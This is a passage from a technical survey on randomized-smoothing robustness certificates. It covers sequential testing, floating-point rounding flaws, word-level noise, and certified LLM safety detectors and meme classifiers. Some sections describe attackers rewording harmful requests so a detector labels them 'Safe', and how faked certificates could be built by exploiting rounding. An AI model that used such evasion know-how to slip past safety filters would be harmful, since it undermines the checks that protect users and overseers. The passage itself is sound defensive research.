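In the other construction, a gambler bets on each answer. Each candidate p has its own game, which would be fair if p were the true probability of "cat". The gambler starts with 1 unit and stakes a fraction q of the current wealth on "cat" and the rest on "not cat", where q is a running estimate of the true probability. A "cat" multiplies the wealth by q/p, and any other answer multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p). In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 1,000 units is at most 1 in 1,000, so the defender can discard p if the wealth reaches that level. The wealth is a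 likelihood ratio with an estimated alternative, and at every step it is an e-value for the hypothesis that p is the true probability.

Suppose the defender wants a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.5, which requires p_A to exceed Φ(1), or about 0.841. If p_A is 0.99 and the gambler knows it, the wealth in the game for 0.841 grows by about 14 percent per copy and passes 1,000 after roughly 50 copies. A gambler who has to learn q needs somewhat more copies.

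Voráček compared both constructions on CIFAR-10 with an earlier method by Horváth and colleagues, which tries up to four fixed sample sizes in turn and gives each a quarter of the error probability.

| Average copies needed to decide | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |
| Powers of two | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Horváth and colleagues | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |

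These savings apply to a yes-or-no question about a preset radius. Finding the largest radius that a picture supports still takes a large sample.

Voráček also improves the Clopper-Pearson bound. A count can take only n + 1 values, so the ordinary bound is usually more cautious than its stated confidence requires. It never fails when the true p_A is above α^(1/n). Adding a random draw makes the error probability exactly α, as it did for the coin test, and no other valid bound excludes values below the true one better. The gain is greatest when p_A is near 1, where the radius is most sensitive to it. However, when all the copies agree, about one draw in a thousand gives a bound that excludes every possible value of p_A, including 1, and the defender then knows that the bound has failed.

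### Cheaper estimates and what they give up

Large models make every noisy copy expensive. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, studied how much a smaller sample costs. If p_A is mostly above 0.7 across the inputs, they estimate that the average radius from n copies, as a share of what unlimited copies would give, is about

1 − 1.64 z/√n, where z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2)

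For α = 0.001, z is 3.29, so the formula gives 46 percent for 100 copies, 83 percent for 1,000 and 95 percent for 10,000. The estimated drop in certified accuracy, averaged over thresholds, is at most about z/√n.

The experiments used LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about pictures, and paired harmful requests with an image that an attacker might alter to make the model comply. The model replied to noisy copies of the image, and a second language model judged each reply harmful or harmless. With 100 copies, the average radius was about 60 percent of the radius from 1,000 copies and half the radius from 10,000. Certified accuracy fell less, and was only about 10 percent lower than with 1,000 copies and 15 percent lower than with 10,000. On four data-centre graphics cards, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38, compared with about 1.6 seconds for an ordinary reply.

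Seferis and colleagues report using two to three orders of magnitude fewer copies "with minimal loss". This is a fair description of the accuracy, but the average radius falls by half at 100 copies, and no radius above 1.5σ can be certified with that many. Their procedure uses the same set of copies both to guess the class and to bound its probability. In the two-class case, this can at most double the chance of a false certificate.

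*RRISE* avoids sampling at the time of use by training a second network to predict p_A from the clean picture in one pass. It then measures how far the predictions tend to overshoot on a separate calibration set. Subtracting a fixed margin from every prediction makes it a valid lower bound with a chosen probability. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling, and after about 100,000 pictures the method had saved as much computation as the training used. Unlike in ordinary sampling, the probability refers to a random picture from the same source as the calibration set, so the predictions may be consistently too high for some kinds of picture. The guarantee also does not cover a picture that an attacker has chosen or altered, because such a picture is not a random draw from that source.

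*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices. It applies the Clopper-Pearson bound to samples from its approximation of the network's outputs, so the stated confidence covers only the sampling error.

### When rounding breaks the proof

Both inferences assume exact arithmetic, but computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each operation. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that this rounding can produce a false certificate no matter how many copies the defender draws.

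Their simplest example has a single pixel with brightness 210/255, or about 0.82, and noise with σ = 0.5. When a computer adds noise to this value and rounds, the result can be only some of the numbers it can store, and which ones depends on the starting value. The base classifier subtracts 0.82 from the noisy pixel, adds it back, and returns class 1 if the result is unchanged. It returns class 1 for practically every noisy copy of the original pixel, but for only 46 percent of the noisy copies of a black pixel. The standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around the original pixel (1.26 with the cruder bound in their printed code), although the black pixel, 0.82 away, gets the other class.

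The lemma still holds. As a test between the two pixels, this classifier has a size of almost zero and a power of 54 percent. With true Gaussian noise, no test with a size below the 0.00007 that the sample supports could have a power above 2 percent. The formula assumes Gaussian noise, but the noise here is rounded, so the premise of known noise is false.

Pictures make the problem worse because every pixel value can reveal a little about the original. Voráček and Hein constructed a classifier that correctly classifies each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures with a certified radius of 3, even though each picture has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could use this construction to fake certificates on a test set it knew in advance. Voráček and Hein found no sign that ordinary networks exploit rounding in this way.

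The repair rounds each noisy pixel to a whole brightness step before it enters the network. The rounding counts as part of the base classifier, so the Gaussian formula still applies. The rounded pixel has finitely many possible values, so the program can sample it directly using random integers and probabilities calculated to high precision, instead of adding noise and rounding the sum. In the one-pixel example, the certified radius drops to 0.6, which is correct. Certified accuracy on ordinary networks hardly changes.

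With fresh noise for each picture, the repair raises certification time from 9.8 to 31.7 seconds on CIFAR-10, and from 8.7 to 129 seconds on ImageNet with 10,000 copies. Reusing the same noise for all pictures removes nearly all of the extra time. Each certificate is still valid on its own, but the errors on different pictures are no longer independent. Cohen and colleagues' correction to test-set accuracy assumes independence, so it no longer applies, but dividing α by the number of pictures still works. Not everyone has adopted the repair. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, for example, limits its confidence statements to real arithmetic.

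Certificates that need no sampling have rounding errors too. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched just inside the computed radius for alterations that changed the classifier's answer. When they measured the alterations in ordinary computer arithmetic, they succeeded against more than half of random linear classifiers and up to 15 percent of the time against a neural network certified by a leading verification program. When they used a rigorous upper limit on the alterations' length, they still succeeded, but less often. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the error depends on the model and the data, and some attacks worked even after a reduction of 0.1. Jin and colleagues instead calculate the radius with intervals whose ends the computer always rounds outward, and use the lower end.

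## Discrete and mixed inputs: ties, knapsacks and joint thresholds

Gaussian noise can be added to pixel values, but not to words or to categories such as "married" and "single". To smooth a classifier of text or categorical records, the defender instead replaces some entries at random. The size of an attack is then the number of entries it changes.

The lemma still gives the worst case. Gaussian noise produces no ties in the likelihood ratio, but under word noise the ratio takes only a few values, so many noisy copies tie. The worst-case classifier may then have to answer "cat" for part of a group of tied copies and give another answer for the rest.

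### Split outcomes and whole outcomes

If the outcomes A to D from the lemma's example are the only possible noisy copies, a classifier with a p_A of 0.90 gets no certificate, because its probability of "cat" could fall to 0.50. But it can fall that far only if the classifier answers at random on C. The last two columns compare this worst case with the worst case for classifiers that give a fixed answer on each outcome.

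| Outcome | Probability, original | Probability, altered | Ratio | "Cat", random answers allowed | "Cat", fixed answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 | always | always |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.67 | always | always |
| C | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2 | two times in three | always |
| D | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8 | never | never |
| Total "cat", original | | | | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Total "cat", altered | | | | 0.50 | 0.60 |

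A greedy procedure, the lemma's shopping argument in reverse, produces the classifier with random answers. It goes through the outcomes in order of increasing ratio and answers "cat" on each until their total probability under the original reaches 0.90.

With fixed answers, no set of outcomes has a total of exactly 0.90 under the original, so "cat" must exceed it. Of the sets that do, the one with the lowest total after the alteration includes all of C, and that total is 0.60. "Cat" keeps its majority, so the same p_A now yields a certificate.

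*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats the two cases as the fractional and the 0-1 knapsack problem. Its 0-1 version requires a total of at least p_A, because in practice p_A is a lower confidence bound from samples and need not equal the total of any set. The 0-1 version is valid for an ordinary network, which gives one fixed answer to each input. A classifier needs the fractional version if it returns a score or includes a random step, such as a denoiser that samples its repairs.

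The 0-1 bound is never weaker, but it can take a great deal of computation. The exact method goes through the outcomes one by one. For each total probability that a set of outcomes can have under the original input, it records the lowest total that such a set can have under the altered input. Four outcomes have at most 16 such totals, but each additional outcome can double that number. If an attacker changes 20 words and the vocabulary has 50,257 entries, noise can fill those 20 positions in about 10⁹⁴ ways.

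The extra work probably gains little on long texts. The greedy solution splits at most one outcome, so the two bounds differ by no more than that outcome's probability under the altered input. In the table, the split outcome is C, which has probability 0.30, and the bounds differ by 0.10. Any single noisy version of a long text usually has a tiny probability. Chen and colleagues used the fractional version in all their experiments.

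The fractional version is fast because outcomes with equal ratios are interchangeable, so the greedy procedure needs only the list of ratios and the total probability of the outcomes at each one. This approach goes back to *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019), which gave guarantees against attackers that change a limited number of input entries and tested them on images and molecules. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* describes their method as a linear program with one variable for each group of equal ratios, and traces the version of the lemma behind it to a 1950 paper by Tocher. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) lists seven other papers with smoothing schemes for attacks of this kind.

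### Hiding words

The simplest word noise replaces each word with a mask, independently with probability β. Suppose an attacker changes "The film was good" to "The film was bad". The noisy copies of these two sentences fall into three kinds.

- If "good" is visible, the copy can only have come from the original, so the ratio is 0.
- If a mask covers the last word, the copy is equally probable under both texts, so the ratio is 1.
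- If "bad" is visible, the copy can only have come from the altered text. It adds nothing to p_A, and the worst-case classifier gives it the wrong answer.

If the attacker changes d words, a noisy copy of the original hides all of them with probability β^d. At least one of the original words stays visible with probability 1 − β^d. The worst-case classifier gives the right answer on these revealing copies first, because they never occur after the alteration and cost it nothing. Only what is left of p_A has to come from copies with a ratio of 1, and that part survives in full. Therefore

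lowest probability of the right answer = p_A − (1 − β^d)

or zero if this is negative.

A majority vote needs very heavy masking to give a certificate. If β is 0.9 and p_A is 0.95, the bound is 0.54 for five changed words and 0.48 for six, so the certificate covers five. But the classifier has to be right 95 percent of the time with nine words in ten hidden. With the same p_A and a β of 0.25, the bound for one changed word is 0.20, which is too low to certify. Even a perfect classifier gets no certificate unless β is above one half, because the bound for one changed word is at most β.

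The alternative is to ask for less than a majority. If the defender only needs the probability to stay at or above some threshold τ, the certificate covers the largest whole number d with

d ≤ log(1 − p_A + τ) / log β

### Replacing words at random

Uniform noise replaces a word, again with probability β, by another word drawn at random from the vocabulary. Any text can now turn into any other, so no noisy copy proves where it came from. If V is the size of the vocabulary, each particular replacement has probability α = β/(V − 1), and a word stays as it is with probability 1 − β. Let i be the number of changed positions at which the noisy copy differs from the original, and j the number at which it differs from the altered text. The ratio is

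(α / (1 − β))^(j − i)

Positions that the attacker left alone cancel out. The number of noisy versions of the changed words with a given i and j is

C(d, i) · C(i, d − j) · (V − 2)^(i + j − d)

where C(d, i) is the number of ways to choose i positions out of d. Each such version has probability α^i (1 − β)^(d − i) under the original. For 20 changed words there are 231 groups, which a computer sorts immediately.

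How much this helps depends on the vocabulary size. With one changed entry, β = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, the noisy copy of a yes-or-no category shows the original value with probability 0.75 before the alteration and 0.25 after it. The greedy procedure takes all the copies that show the original value and three fifths of the others, which gives 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70. This is well above one half, whereas masking gives 0.15. With 50,257 words, uniform noise also gives 0.15, because a random replacement almost never produces the attacker's word and so has nearly the same effect as masking.

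Chen and colleagues prove that uniform noise is never worse than masking at the same p_A, β and threshold, provided β is at most 1 − 1/V. This is because one can turn masked text into uniformly noisy text without seeing the original, by filling the masks with random words and occasionally replacing a visible word. Any classifier of uniformly noisy text therefore corresponds to a classifier of masked text, so the worst case for uniform noise cannot be worse than the worst case for masking. The two bounds converge as the vocabulary grows.

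They also compared the two certificates at twelve combinations of β and p_A with a vocabulary of 50,257. The radii differed at only one, β = 0.25 and p_A = 0.93754, where uniform noise covers two changed words and masking covers one. That p_A is just above 1 − β², the point where the masking bound for two words begins to rise from zero. In practice, the choice of noise depends more on which one the classifier handles better.

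### Certificates for safety detectors

Chen and colleagues applied these bounds to safety detectors, language models instructed to label a user's request "Safe" or "Unsafe". The attacker rewords a harmful request so that the detector labels it "Safe". The certificate measures the attack by the number of tokens changed, where tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads. A separate model repairs each noisy copy of the request before it reaches the detector. The smoothed detector flags the request if the share of noisy copies labelled "Unsafe" is at least 0.000046, instead of one half.

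The experiments used 50 harmful requests from a public collection, with a million noisy copies of each and 99 percent confidence for each certificate. When the attacker could change tokens anywhere and β was 0.1, the average certified radius with GPT-4o as the detector was 2.02 tokens for uniform noise and 2.00 for masking. With the smaller Llama-3-8B, the averages were 1.54 and 1.82. Computing all the certificates took about two weeks on eight data-centre graphics cards.

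Changing a few words can make a harmful request harmless, so a radius much larger than two tokens would be suspicious. The authors estimated how many tokens one must change in each request to remove the harmful meaning. A correct detector can be robust only to fewer changes than that, which gave an average ceiling of 2.12 tokens.

Masking noise has the same limit. If a request has K critical words and the detector labels it "Safe" whenever all of them are hidden, then p_A is at most 1 − β^K. The masking bound then gives β^d ≥ β^K + τ, so d must be smaller than K. When GPT-4o repaired the masked texts for the Llama detector, the average radius rose to 2.76, above this limit. Chen and colleagues explain that GPT-4o can guess a harmful request from the context even after the critical words have changed. Some of those certificates may therefore guarantee an "Unsafe" label for requests that are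 no longer harmful.

The other experiment concerns text added to the end of a request. The first ten tokens stay fixed, and the noise affects the rest of the request and 20 repetitions of a padding string. With β = 0.25 and the Llama detector, the average radius was 6.41 tokens for uniform noise and 6.57 for masking. These radii count substitutions inside this region, so they do not mean that a user can append any six tokens to any request. The certificates do not cover insertions or deletions in general.

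The radius of 6.57 also depends heavily on the settings. With p_A = 1, the masking formula gives at most log 0.000046 / log 0.25, or 7.2, so no detector could have a radius above 7. At β = 0.1 the limit is 4 and the measured average was 3.87, so the radius there depends mostly on β and the threshold and hardly at all on the detector.

Repeating each request five times raised the estimated ceiling from 2.12 to 14.60 tokens, because an attacker would have to change the critical words in every copy. The certified radius for uniform noise at β = 0.25 rose only to 6.62. Chen and colleagues calculate that even the best p_A this noise allows would give a radius of 7.96, so most of the gap between the certified radius and the ceiling comes from the noise and the threshold rather than the detector. They suggest noise that treats important words differently from unimportant ones, but nobody yet has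 a tractable tight certificate for it.

### Why separate certificates do not combine

Many inputs have both continuous and discrete entries. A meme has a picture and a caption, and a tax record has numbers and categories. Even if one certificate covers small changes to the picture and another covers two changed words, the classifier's answer may still change when both changes are made together.

In this example, a record has one yes-or-no category and one number. The noise flips the category with probability 0.25 and adds a Gaussian with σ = 1 to the number, and p_A is 0.9. If the attacker only flips the category, the probability of the right answer stays at or above 0.70, as calculated above. If the attacker only raises the number by 1, the probability stays at or above Φ(1.28 − 1), or 0.61. Each change is safe on its own, but together they can lower the probability to 0.42.

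The noise acts independently on the two parts, so the likelihood ratio of the whole record is the product of the two ratios. The worst-case classifier puts a single threshold on this product. In the example, it gives the right answer when the noisy number is less than 2.50 above its original value if the category is unflipped, or less than 0.30 above if it is flipped. Separate thresholds for the category and the number cannot describe this region.

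Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this point with a more abstract counterexample in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. A discrete part takes the value a, with ratio 1, or b, with a very large ratio M. A continuous part z has Gaussian noise with σ = 1 and a shift of r. The logarithm of the joint ratio is

log(discrete ratio) + r z − r²/2

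so the cutoff on z is lower for b than for a, by (log M)/r. (The ratios need a small correction. If a and b are the only values, their probabilities must add up to 1 both before and after the alteration, so the ratio for a has to be slightly below 1. The argument is unaffected.)

Their main theorem turns the joint problem into a search for one number. Let w stand for a noisy version of the discrete part, with probability p(w) under the original, q(w) under the altered input and ratio γ(w) = q(w)/p(w). The attacker shifts the continuous part by a distance r. For a threshold t on the product of the ratios, define

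u(w) = [ r²/2 + σ²(log t − log γ(w)) ] / (σ r)

This is the cutoff for the continuous part, in standard deviations from the original, when the discrete part comes out as w. The threshold has to satisfy

Σ p(w) Φ(u(w)) = p_A

and the lowest probability after the alteration is

Σ q(w) Φ(u(w) − r/σ)

The left-hand side of the first equation strictly increases with t, so exactly one t solves it, and bisection can find it. In the example with the category and the number, t is about 2.46. The Gaussian noise also breaks the ties in the discrete part, so the worst-case classifier gives a fixed answer on every noisy input, and the fractional and 0-1 problems become equivalent.

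The lowest probability never rises as r grows, so one calculation at the largest allowed r covers all smaller shifts. For uniform word noise, only the number of changed words matters. The defender therefore needs only one calculation for each pair of limits, which adds less than a second per input to the model's running time.

An earlier certificate in *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* joins the two kinds of noise differently. It selects each pixel with probability s, adds Gaussian noise only to the selected pixels, and lets the classifier see which ones they are. If the attacker changes r pixels, all of them are selected with probability s^r. With Δ = 1 − s^r and an alteration of length ε, the lowest probability is

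(1 − Δ) · Φ( Φ⁻¹( (p_A − Δ)/(1 − Δ) ) − ε/σ )

The worst-case classifier first uses up Δ on copies that leave at least one changed pixel without noise, as with masking. The Gaussian bound then applies to the remaining copies. For three changed pixels, s = 0.85 and p_A = 0.95, the certified length is 0.50σ, compared with 1.64σ when every pixel gets noise. The selective version therefore needs a higher p_A or a larger σ to be worthwhile, and both are possible because most of the noise-free pixels help the classifier. On CIFAR-10, against attackers who change at most three pixels by a total length of 0.35, it achieved combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy that neither full Gaussian noise nor masking matched.

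### Pictures with captions

Delattre and colleagues tested their certificate on memes that are hateful only when the picture and caption are combined. The detector, LLaVA-Guard, labels the two as a pair. In one meme, the caption is "Look how many people love you", and the detector labels both the caption and the picture safe when given each alone. The attacker may alter the picture slightly and append tokens to the caption. The defender flags the meme if the share of noisy copies labeled "Unsafe" stays above 0.000046, the threshold from Chen and colleagues.

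| Average certified limits | Picture (Euclidean length) | Appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on the picture only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Noise on the text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint certificate | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The two numbers in the joint certificate's row do not hold at the same time, so the certificate may give up more than the row suggests. The picture radius of 3.76 allows for one appended token. The averages also come from 100 of the 400 memes, chosen because at least one method could certify something for them. The share of memes certified for a given pair of limits is more informative. It was 38 percent with σ = 0.5, a picture alteration of length 0.5 and three appended tokens. At five or more tokens, almost no memes were certified, even with practically no change to the picture.

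The drawback of joint protection is clearer when the attacker can change tokens anywhere in the caption. The average was then 1.02 tokens with noise on the text alone and 0.33 with the joint certificate. Noise throughout the caption also made the detector less accurate. With σ = 1 and β = 0.25, its smoothed accuracy was 33 percent, compared with 91 percent when only the appended region had word noise.

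Such memes may be rare outside a purpose-built collection. In a broader safety benchmark of 1,680 samples, only 7.5 percent were unsafe only because of the combination of text and picture. For these samples, the average limits were 3.62 tokens for the text and a radius of 3.37 for the picture, similar to the results for the memes.

The theorem also applies to records that contain both numbers and categories. When a linear classifier predicted income from census data, more than 30 percent of records had a correct and certified answer for numerical changes up to a length of 1.9, if all categories stayed fixed. If the attacker could also change two categories, the certificates extended only to a length of 0.75.

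### What a threshold of 0.000046 guarantees

A certificate can use any threshold τ in place of one half. For Gaussian noise the radius becomes

σ (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

With a threshold of one half, the second term is zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.000046 adds 3.91σ to every radius. For the cat photograph with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius grows from 0.64 to 2.60, although the classifier has not improved. The certificate now guarantees only that more than 0.0046 percent of noisy copies are still classified as "cat".

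If the meme averages in the table come from σ = 1, as a matching figure elsewhere in the paper suggests, the threshold alone accounts for 3.91 of the 3.99 in the picture-only row. With a majority vote, that average would be close to zero or negative.

A low threshold can still make sense for a safety detector. The defender may prefer many false alarms to one missed attack, and can flag a request if even one noisy copy in 22,000 looks harmful. The certificate then guarantees that the request stays flagged under any change within the certified radius. Word noise also leaves little alternative to a low threshold. Chen and colleagues examined six configurations in which the lower bound on p_A averaged about 0.95. The average radius was about 1.6 tokens at a threshold of 0.000046, about 1.1 at 0.001, and zero at 0.1 or one half.

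Delattre and colleagues argue that the threshold is conservative because certification requires the detector to be highly confident in its "Unsafe" label. The threshold is conservative about letting harmful content through, but it makes the robustness claim lenient, because a lower threshold is easier to stay above. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that smaller values give larger radii but "tolerate weaker confidence".

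The drawback is false alarms, and nobody has measured their rate well. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by running harmless prompts through the detector with 100,000 noisy copies of each. When the detector flagged none of the copies, the 99 percent upper bound on the true share flagged was 1 − 0.01^(1/100,000), or 0.000046. They point out that they chose the threshold on these same prompts, and that the result doesn't establish a zero false-alarm rate for harmless requests in general. Their detector also had instructions to answer "Safe" in unclear cases. Delattre and colleagues reused this threshold for a different detector that also processes images. They checked that Gaussian noise alone did not produce "Unsafe" labels, but random words in a caption could also cause false alarms.

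Random replacement can produce strange sentences, and the model that repairs them can make a harmless request sound harmful. This hardly matters under a majority vote, but here a harmless request is flagged if the repaired text sounds harmful more than about five times in 100,000. An attacker can also cause false alarms easily, because the certificate protects only the "Unsafe" label.

A low threshold also means that the detector must check many noisy copies of each request. If an attack pushes the "Unsafe" share down to 0.000046, a detector that checks 100 copies has less than a 0.5 percent chance of finding a harmful one. It needs about 100,000 copies to find one with 99 percent probability. Most attacks would not come near the lemma's worst case, so fewer copies would often suffice, but the certificate would no longer guarantee that the detector will detect the attack.

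## What a single probability leaves out

The Gaussian certificate uses only a lower bound on the base classifier's clean probability, so it must hold even for a classifier whose decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the attack. Few real networks have such a boundary, so the certified radius can be far below the distance at which the prediction changes, even though the certificate is tight. A defender who measures more about the network can rule out some of the bad cases and may then prove a larger radius.

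### How large the gap is

Cohen and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier smoothed with noise of σ = 0.25. For each picture that it classified correctly with a certified radius R, they took 20 steps towards a misclassification, estimating the best direction at each step from 1,000 noisy copies. The attack succeeded on 17 percent of these pictures within a distance of 1.5R and on 53 percent within 2R.

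So for about half of the pictures, the true radius is less than twice the certified one. The attack's failures on the other pictures are weaker evidence, because it maximised a stand-in for the quantity that decides the vote, and Cohen and colleagues did not try to design a strong attack on smoothed classifiers. Those pictures may be much safer than their certificates guarantee, or a better attack may succeed on them too.

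Some of the gap comes from sampling. With 100,000 copies and σ = 0.25, no picture can get a certified radius above about 0.95, and *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* notes that many ImageNet pictures are exactly at that limit. More copies would increase the certified radius of those pictures, but the defender needs a different kind of measurement for the rest.

### The lemma with several constraints

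Suppose the defender runs the base classifier under n kinds of noise around the original picture, with densities g₁ to gₙ, and records how often it answers "cat" under each. Let f₁ be the density of noisy copies of the altered picture. The generalised Neyman-Pearson lemma identifies the classifier that answers "cat" least often under f₁, given those n measurements. It answers "cat" exactly where

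f₁(z) ≤ k₁g₁(z) + … + kₙgₙ(z)

The defender has to choose nonnegative weights k₁ to kₙ so that this classifier matches the measurements. With only one kind of noise, the condition reduces to the ordinary cutoff on the likelihood ratio.

The proof is almost the same as before. Let h(z) be the probability that some other classifier answers "cat" on z, and let h∗(z) be 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. The product

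(h(z) − h∗(z)) · (f₁(z) − k₁g₁(z) − … − kₙgₙ(z))

is never negative, because both factors are at most zero where h∗ is 1 and at least zero where h∗ is 0. Summing over all z shows that if h gives "cat" at least as often as h∗ under every gᵢ, it also does so under f₁.

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) credits this version to a 1952 paper by Chernoff and Scheffé. Dantzig and Wald had published a paper on the same problem in 1951.

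Measuring the probability at a second noise level can greatly increase the certified radius. The earlier one-number classifier returns "truck" only between −0.61 and 0.61. With σ = 1, its clean probability of 0.54 certifies a radius of only 0.10, although its true radius is infinite. With σ = 2, it returns "cat" with probability 0.76. The half-space that limits the radius to 0.10 would return "cat" with probability 0.52, so the second measurement rules it out.

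Only one classifier fits both numbers. We can treat the base classifier as a test of N(0,1) against N(0,4), where answering "cat" means choosing the alternative. The likelihood ratio grows with distance from zero, so the most powerful test answers "cat" outside an interval centred on zero. At a size of 0.54, this test has a power of 0.76, which is what the defender measured. The base classifier must therefore be this test, by the uniqueness part of the lemma, so the two probabilities together prove that its radius is infinite.

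This conclusion holds only if the probabilities are known exactly. If we know from samples only that the second probability is at least 0.75, other classifiers also fit the data and the certified radius falls to about 0.58. That is still almost six times the radius from the first measurement alone.

### Probing with many noise levels

Ettedgui and colleagues let the defender study the base classifier with different noise from that used by the smoothed classifier. This extra noise affects only the certificate, so it does not reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. The certificate also cannot get worse, since each exact measurement can only rule out possible base classifiers.

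A single probability can miss a lot when the noise is drawn uniformly from a ball around the input. Suppose the base classifier answers "cat" everywhere. The noise never leaves the ball, so the certificate must allow for a classifier that answers "truck" at every point outside it. After the input is altered, the guaranteed probability of "cat" is only the share of the shifted ball that overlaps the original one. In high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, and a small shift removes most of the overlap. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, shifting the ball by a twentieth of its radius lowers the guaranteed probability to about 17 percent, although the true probability is still 100 percent.

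The certificate also underestimates the probability of "cat" when "truck" occupies a narrow cone whose tip is at the picture, because a single probability doesn't measure how sharply the boundary curves. The error increases as the cone narrows, and for a narrow enough cone it approaches 1 as the dimension grows.

If the uniform-noise certificate is exact for a picture, the probability of the right answer must fall as the ball of noise grows. Ettedgui and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks with balls of radius 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, then enlarged each ball by 0.05. The probability rose for nearly half of the correctly classified pictures. The certificates for those pictures are therefore too small, though the test does not measure by how much.

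In principle, enough measurements close the gap completely. The proof involves dividing the input space into small cells and measuring the classifier on each one, which recovers the classifier's boundary to any desired precision. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Splitting the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture in two gives 2³⁰⁷² cells.

Prior knowledge reduces the work required. If the defender knows that the boundary is a cone with its tip at a known point, two noise levels are enough to find its angle and calculate the exact robustness, but nobody knows anything that specific about an image network. Ettedgui and colleagues also simplify some of the calculations. With Gaussian noise, for example, the defender can check a set of weights by sampling in two dimensions instead of thousands. Finding the right weights is still a hard optimisation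 problem, and they left a working implementation to future research.

### A second noise distribution on photographs

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022; not the Li and colleagues who used Rényi divergence) built a working method in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*. It adds one measurement, usually under a weaker version of the smoothing noise or a version cut off beyond a certain length. They use optimisation theory to show that the worst case is the same kind of region, where one density is below a weighted sum of two others. Searching for the two weights takes little time compared with running the network.

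The comparison below uses the same smoothing noise for both certificates, a modified Gaussian whose length varies much more from copy to copy than an ordinary Gaussian's. Each certificate uses 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, and the double method uses half of them for each measurement.

| Radius | ImageNet certified accuracy, one probability | Two probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.0% | 48.4% |
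| 1.0 | 33.2% | 35.3% |
| 1.5 | 21.4% | 23.3% |
| 2.0 | 13.7% | 18.7% |
| 3.0 | 3.6% | 5.7% |

At radius 2.0, the second measurement also raised certified accuracy from 4.1 to 6.4 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 25.5 to 34.1 percent on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

These improvements to the certificate did not produce a new record. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian noise, with the best training methods and a single probability, did about as well or slightly better. They suggest that training methods designed for their certificate could change this, since existing methods are meant to raise the clean probability.

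Two earlier groups had used the slope of the smoothed classifier at the original picture in addition to the probability. The slope shows how quickly the vote changes nearby. According to Li and colleagues, this gives only a marginal improvement and needs many samples.

### Using the confidence scores

Most networks produce a score between 0 and 1 for each class, but an ordinary vote discards these scores. A noisy copy that the network labels "cat" with a score of 0.51 counts as much as one with a score of 0.99. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* averages the scores instead. If the average for "cat" stays above one half, it is the highest of any class.

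The lemma applies directly to the average score, but the radius it gives is for the worst possible distribution of scores with that average. Suppose the network gives "cat" a score of 0.55 on every noisy copy. The average is 0.55 wherever the attacker moves the picture, so the true radius is infinite. But a network that scores 1 on a half-space and 0 outside it can have the same average, and its radius is 0.06 when σ = 0.5. From the average alone, the lemma therefore certifies a radius of only 0.06 for both networks.

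The remedy is to apply the lemma once for each level of the score. Let the levels be s₁ < s₂ < … < sₙ, let s₀ be the lowest possible score, and let pⱼ be the probability that a noisy copy scores at least sⱼ. After an alteration of length R, the average is at least

s₀ + Σ (sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(pⱼ) − R/σ)

The worst-case network now descends in steps along the direction of the attack instead of dropping from 1 to 0 at once.

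For example, suppose the score is 0.95 on 80 percent of noisy copies and 0.30 on the rest, and the defender knows that it never falls below 0.30. The average is 0.82. With σ = 0.5, the average alone gives a radius of 0.46, while the two-step distribution gives 0.67. The radius is larger because the worst-case network can no longer give "cat" a score below 0.30. A network whose scores are nearly always close to 0 or 1 would gain very little.

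The defender has to estimate the whole distribution, but the same set of copies can be used for every level. With 100,000 copies and 99.9 percent confidence, all the estimated probabilities are within about 0.6 percentage points of the truth. In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the certificate based on the distribution was clearly better than the one based on the average, for instance at a radius of 0.25. Both certificates are for average scores, so the comparison does not show an advantage over the ordinary majority vote.

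### Limits on the slope of the network

If a network has a known Lipschitz constant L, its score can fall by at most L per unit of distance, so it cannot jump from 1 to 0 at a boundary as a half-space classifier does. The argument behind the lemma extends to this case. The worst-case score is a ramp that stays at 1, falls with slope L in the direction of the attack, and then stays at 0.

Any other score function that obeys the same limit and has the same average on noisy copies of the original has an average after the attack at least as high as the ramp's. Averaging over the directions at right angles to the attack reduces both to functions of one number. Since no function within the limit can fall faster than the ramp, the other function starts at or below it and can cross it only once, from below to above. The likelihood ratio rises in the same direction, so the attack puts more weight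 on the part where the other function is higher.

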